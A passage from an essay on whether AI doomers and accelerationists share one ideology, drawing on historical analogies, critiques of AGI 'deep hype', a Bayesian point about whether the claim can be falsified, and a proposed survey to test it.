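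People with different forecasts can also support the same policy. Torres wants a ban on AGI too, but thinks nobody is close to building it. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that countries might enforce with military strikes. Brennan replied that a moratorium like the one Torres supports would also need some threat of force behind it. If so, Torres and Yudkowsky may have more in common on policy than Torres's criticism suggests.

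Shared vocabulary is the weakest of these links, because people with opposing aims can use the same terms. A detective and a burglar both know a lot about locks and may use the same words for them.

Doomers and accelerationists may agree less in their forecasts than they appear to. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors argue that every definition of AGI contains a judgement about which abilities matter. They also warn sceptics against treating ideas about AGI as more uniform than they are. OpenAI's definition favours work that makes money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could easily pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, so two people who both expect "AGI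 by 2030" may not expect the same thing.

### Nuclear weapons, oil and industry

The physicists Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US government against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, while Teller campaigned for it. They largely agreed on what such a bomb could do if it worked. They also shared a history and a technical language, and both wanted the United States to be safe.

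Someone could reasonably say that Teller and his opponents shared one ideology. That label might help explain why a few scientists and officials decided the matter in secret, with hardly any public debate. But it would not have helped President Truman decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb. He sided with Teller in January 1950.

Oil companies and climate activists have much less in common than AI doomers and accelerationists do. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming from the same physics that activists cite now. This agreement doesn't make Exxon and Greenpeace one ideology, because neither could easily have concluded anything else from the physics. A shared forecast is better evidence of a shared ideology when both groups could easily have believed something else.

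Expecting AGI was once good evidence that someone belonged to the circle around the Extropians and LessWrong. After the progress of 2026 it is much weaker evidence, because the forecast has become easier to believe. As an invented example, suppose that in 2010, 90% of transhumanists and 1% of other computer scientists expected AGI within their lifetimes. Learning that a computer scientist expected it would then have multiplied the odds that the person was a transhumanist by 90. If half of the other computer scientists expect it now, and the share of transhumanists is still 90%, the same discovery multiplies the odds by only 1.8. The real figures have surely moved in the same direction.

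The most useful comparison for Torres is between Marxists and liberals, who shared values as well as a forecast. Both expected industry to transform society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one Marxist strategy that accepted the aims of the liberal Enlightenment and disputed only the methods. Conservatives could therefore see the two as related. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott complained that Friedrich Hayek, too, had turned his politics into a doctrine, and called Hayek's attack on economic planning "a plan to resist all planning".

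Oakeshott's complaint is useful to someone who distrusts every doctrine and prefers custom, but it would have been nearly useless to a factory owner who wanted to know whether the government was about to take the factory. Likewise, Torres's label helps a reader who asks whether *Homo sapiens* should have posthuman successors, since many people in both camps would say yes and most other people have never considered the question. The label is little help to a legislator deciding whether AI companies should report serious incidents within 72 hours.

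### How a forecast can carry values

Critics can best defend their claim by accepting most of these distinctions but denying that any forecast is politically neutral. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves argues that predictions about AGI are already political, whether the predicted outcome is paradise or disaster.

Ordinary hype is short-lived because investors move on when a product disappoints them. In "deep hype", people promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some uncertain date, so the disappointment may never come. Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that help to keep it going. For example, nobody agrees on what AGI is, when it will arrive, how it will make money or who should govern it. This vagueness lets people present the same technology as the answer to climate change in one speech and as a threat to humanity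 in the next.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls the resulting stories "sociotechnical fictions", imagined things that seem real because they borrow the authority of science. Hopeful and frightening versions both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable. They also make technology leaders look like the obvious people to manage it, and draw attention away from algorithmic bias, lost jobs and environmental damage. One of Altman's other ventures, Worldcoin, offers to verify people's identities in an economy full of AI, so he can sell a remedy for a problem that his own company is helping to create.

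If the members of a parliamentary committee with room for ten witnesses expect superintelligence in three years, they will probably invite the heads of AI companies and alignment researchers. If they expect AI to spread like electricity, they might invite hospital managers, trade unionists and labour economists. Their forecast determines whom they treat as experts and which questions they have time to ask, even if none of them has said that jobs matter less than extinction.

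This effect is real, and it is a good reason not to treat any forecast as politically neutral. But true forecasts have this effect too. Early in a pandemic, a correct prediction of mass deaths makes epidemiologists powerful and pushes other illnesses out of the news. We would not usually say that the epidemiologists share an ideology with the people who want to ignore the virus. We still have to ask whether the forecast is right before we can decide whether the committee has chosen its witnesses badly.

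Belsunces Gonçalves thinks promises about AGI are "nearly impossible to verify" in the present. That is true of colonising the galaxy, which Demis Hassabis has mentioned as a possible result, but less true of forecasts with dates. In 2011 Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and people will soon know whether it arrived, provided they can agree on what counts as AGI. Neither result would prove a single 50% forecast wrong, but a long record of such forecasts can be scored, as Todd has done for other predictions about AI.

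The evidence for a common politics is also weaker than the argument about urgency. Belsunces Gonçalves groups Yudkowsky and Hinton with the "cyberlibertarians", who regard democratic government as an obstacle to innovation, but both men want more government control of AI. The 2023 pause letter also came almost eight weeks before Altman warned the US Senate about AI in May, not six days after, as Belsunces Gonçalves says, so the hearing cannot have prompted it.

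Not all forecasts of disaster make technology leaders the stewards of the future. Altman's version leaves OpenAI in charge of building AGI, while Yudkowsky would close OpenAI's largest data centres. A defender of the deep hype argument could reply that Yudkowsky's warnings helped Altman anyway, but that would not show that the two men want the same thing.

### Whether anything could refute the claim

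When Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree, critics can cite the agreement as evidence of one ideology. When they attack each other, critics can call it a family dispute. If both count as support, the claim is in trouble, because evidence cannot work that way. Let T be the claim that the camps share an ideology, and suppose that an investigation will find either agreement (A) or conflict (C). Then

P(T) = P(T | A) P(A) + P(T | C) P(C).

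The probability we give T before looking is an average of the probabilities we would give it after each result, so the two results can't both raise it. If someone is 60% sure of T, thinks agreement and conflict equally likely, and would become 70% sure after finding agreement, they must drop to 50% after finding conflict.

Torres can fairly answer that real families agree about some things and fight about others. If so, the two camps should agree on final goals and fight over risk and government. This version of the claim is much better because it can be tested. Evidence that the camps want clearly different futures, or that they fight just as hard when AI risk is not at stake, would count against it.

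Arguments about what warnings *do* are harder to test. Buchanan and Levinson give the example of someone explaining that it rained in a forest because the trees needed water, which leaves out what caused the rain. They also report the political theorist Jon Elster's objection that people can always invent another function, and can make functions vague enough to explain facts that seem inconsistent. For example, a critic can say that a chief executive who warns about AI is posing as humanity's guardian, and that he is trying to avoid regulation if he says AI is safe. Both explanations may be correct in particular cases, but a critic who always has one ready will never learn that the chief executive meant what he said.

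The remedy is to look for a mechanism by which warnings useful to companies survive and inconvenient ones disappear. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement but not the call for a prohibition, which is some evidence of such a mechanism because it suggests that companies prefer some warnings to others. But if they favor only the warnings that suit them, that is a poor reason to treat all risk advocates alike.

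In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares forecasts of superintelligence with religious prophecy and finds the same six steps in both: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the pattern is so broad that it can also fit well-founded warnings. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth, their warning would fit several of the steps, and governments would be foolish to treat it as an old anxiety.

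The critics' opponents can protect their position in the same way. Someone who insists there are two ideologies could dismiss every shared belief as part of the background, every shared funder as a coincidence and every defector as an exception, and Torres could then find no quotation that would prove them wrong.

Torres's map of ideologies suggests a fairer test, since it puts AI ethics 36 times as far from effective altruism and e/acc as those two are from each other. Researchers could recruit people from all three groups and ask them all whether they would welcome a superintelligence known to be safe, whether it would matter if no biological humans were left in a thousand years, and whether anyone should be able to overrule the market about which machines to build. The researchers would have to choose the questions before seeing the answers and include some on which Torres expects the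 camps to differ. They should also report results for company leaders, longtermists and the wider public separately. The ratio wouldn't have to be exactly 36, but the map would be wrong if the risk advocates turned out to be as far from the accelerationists as from the AI ethics researchers.
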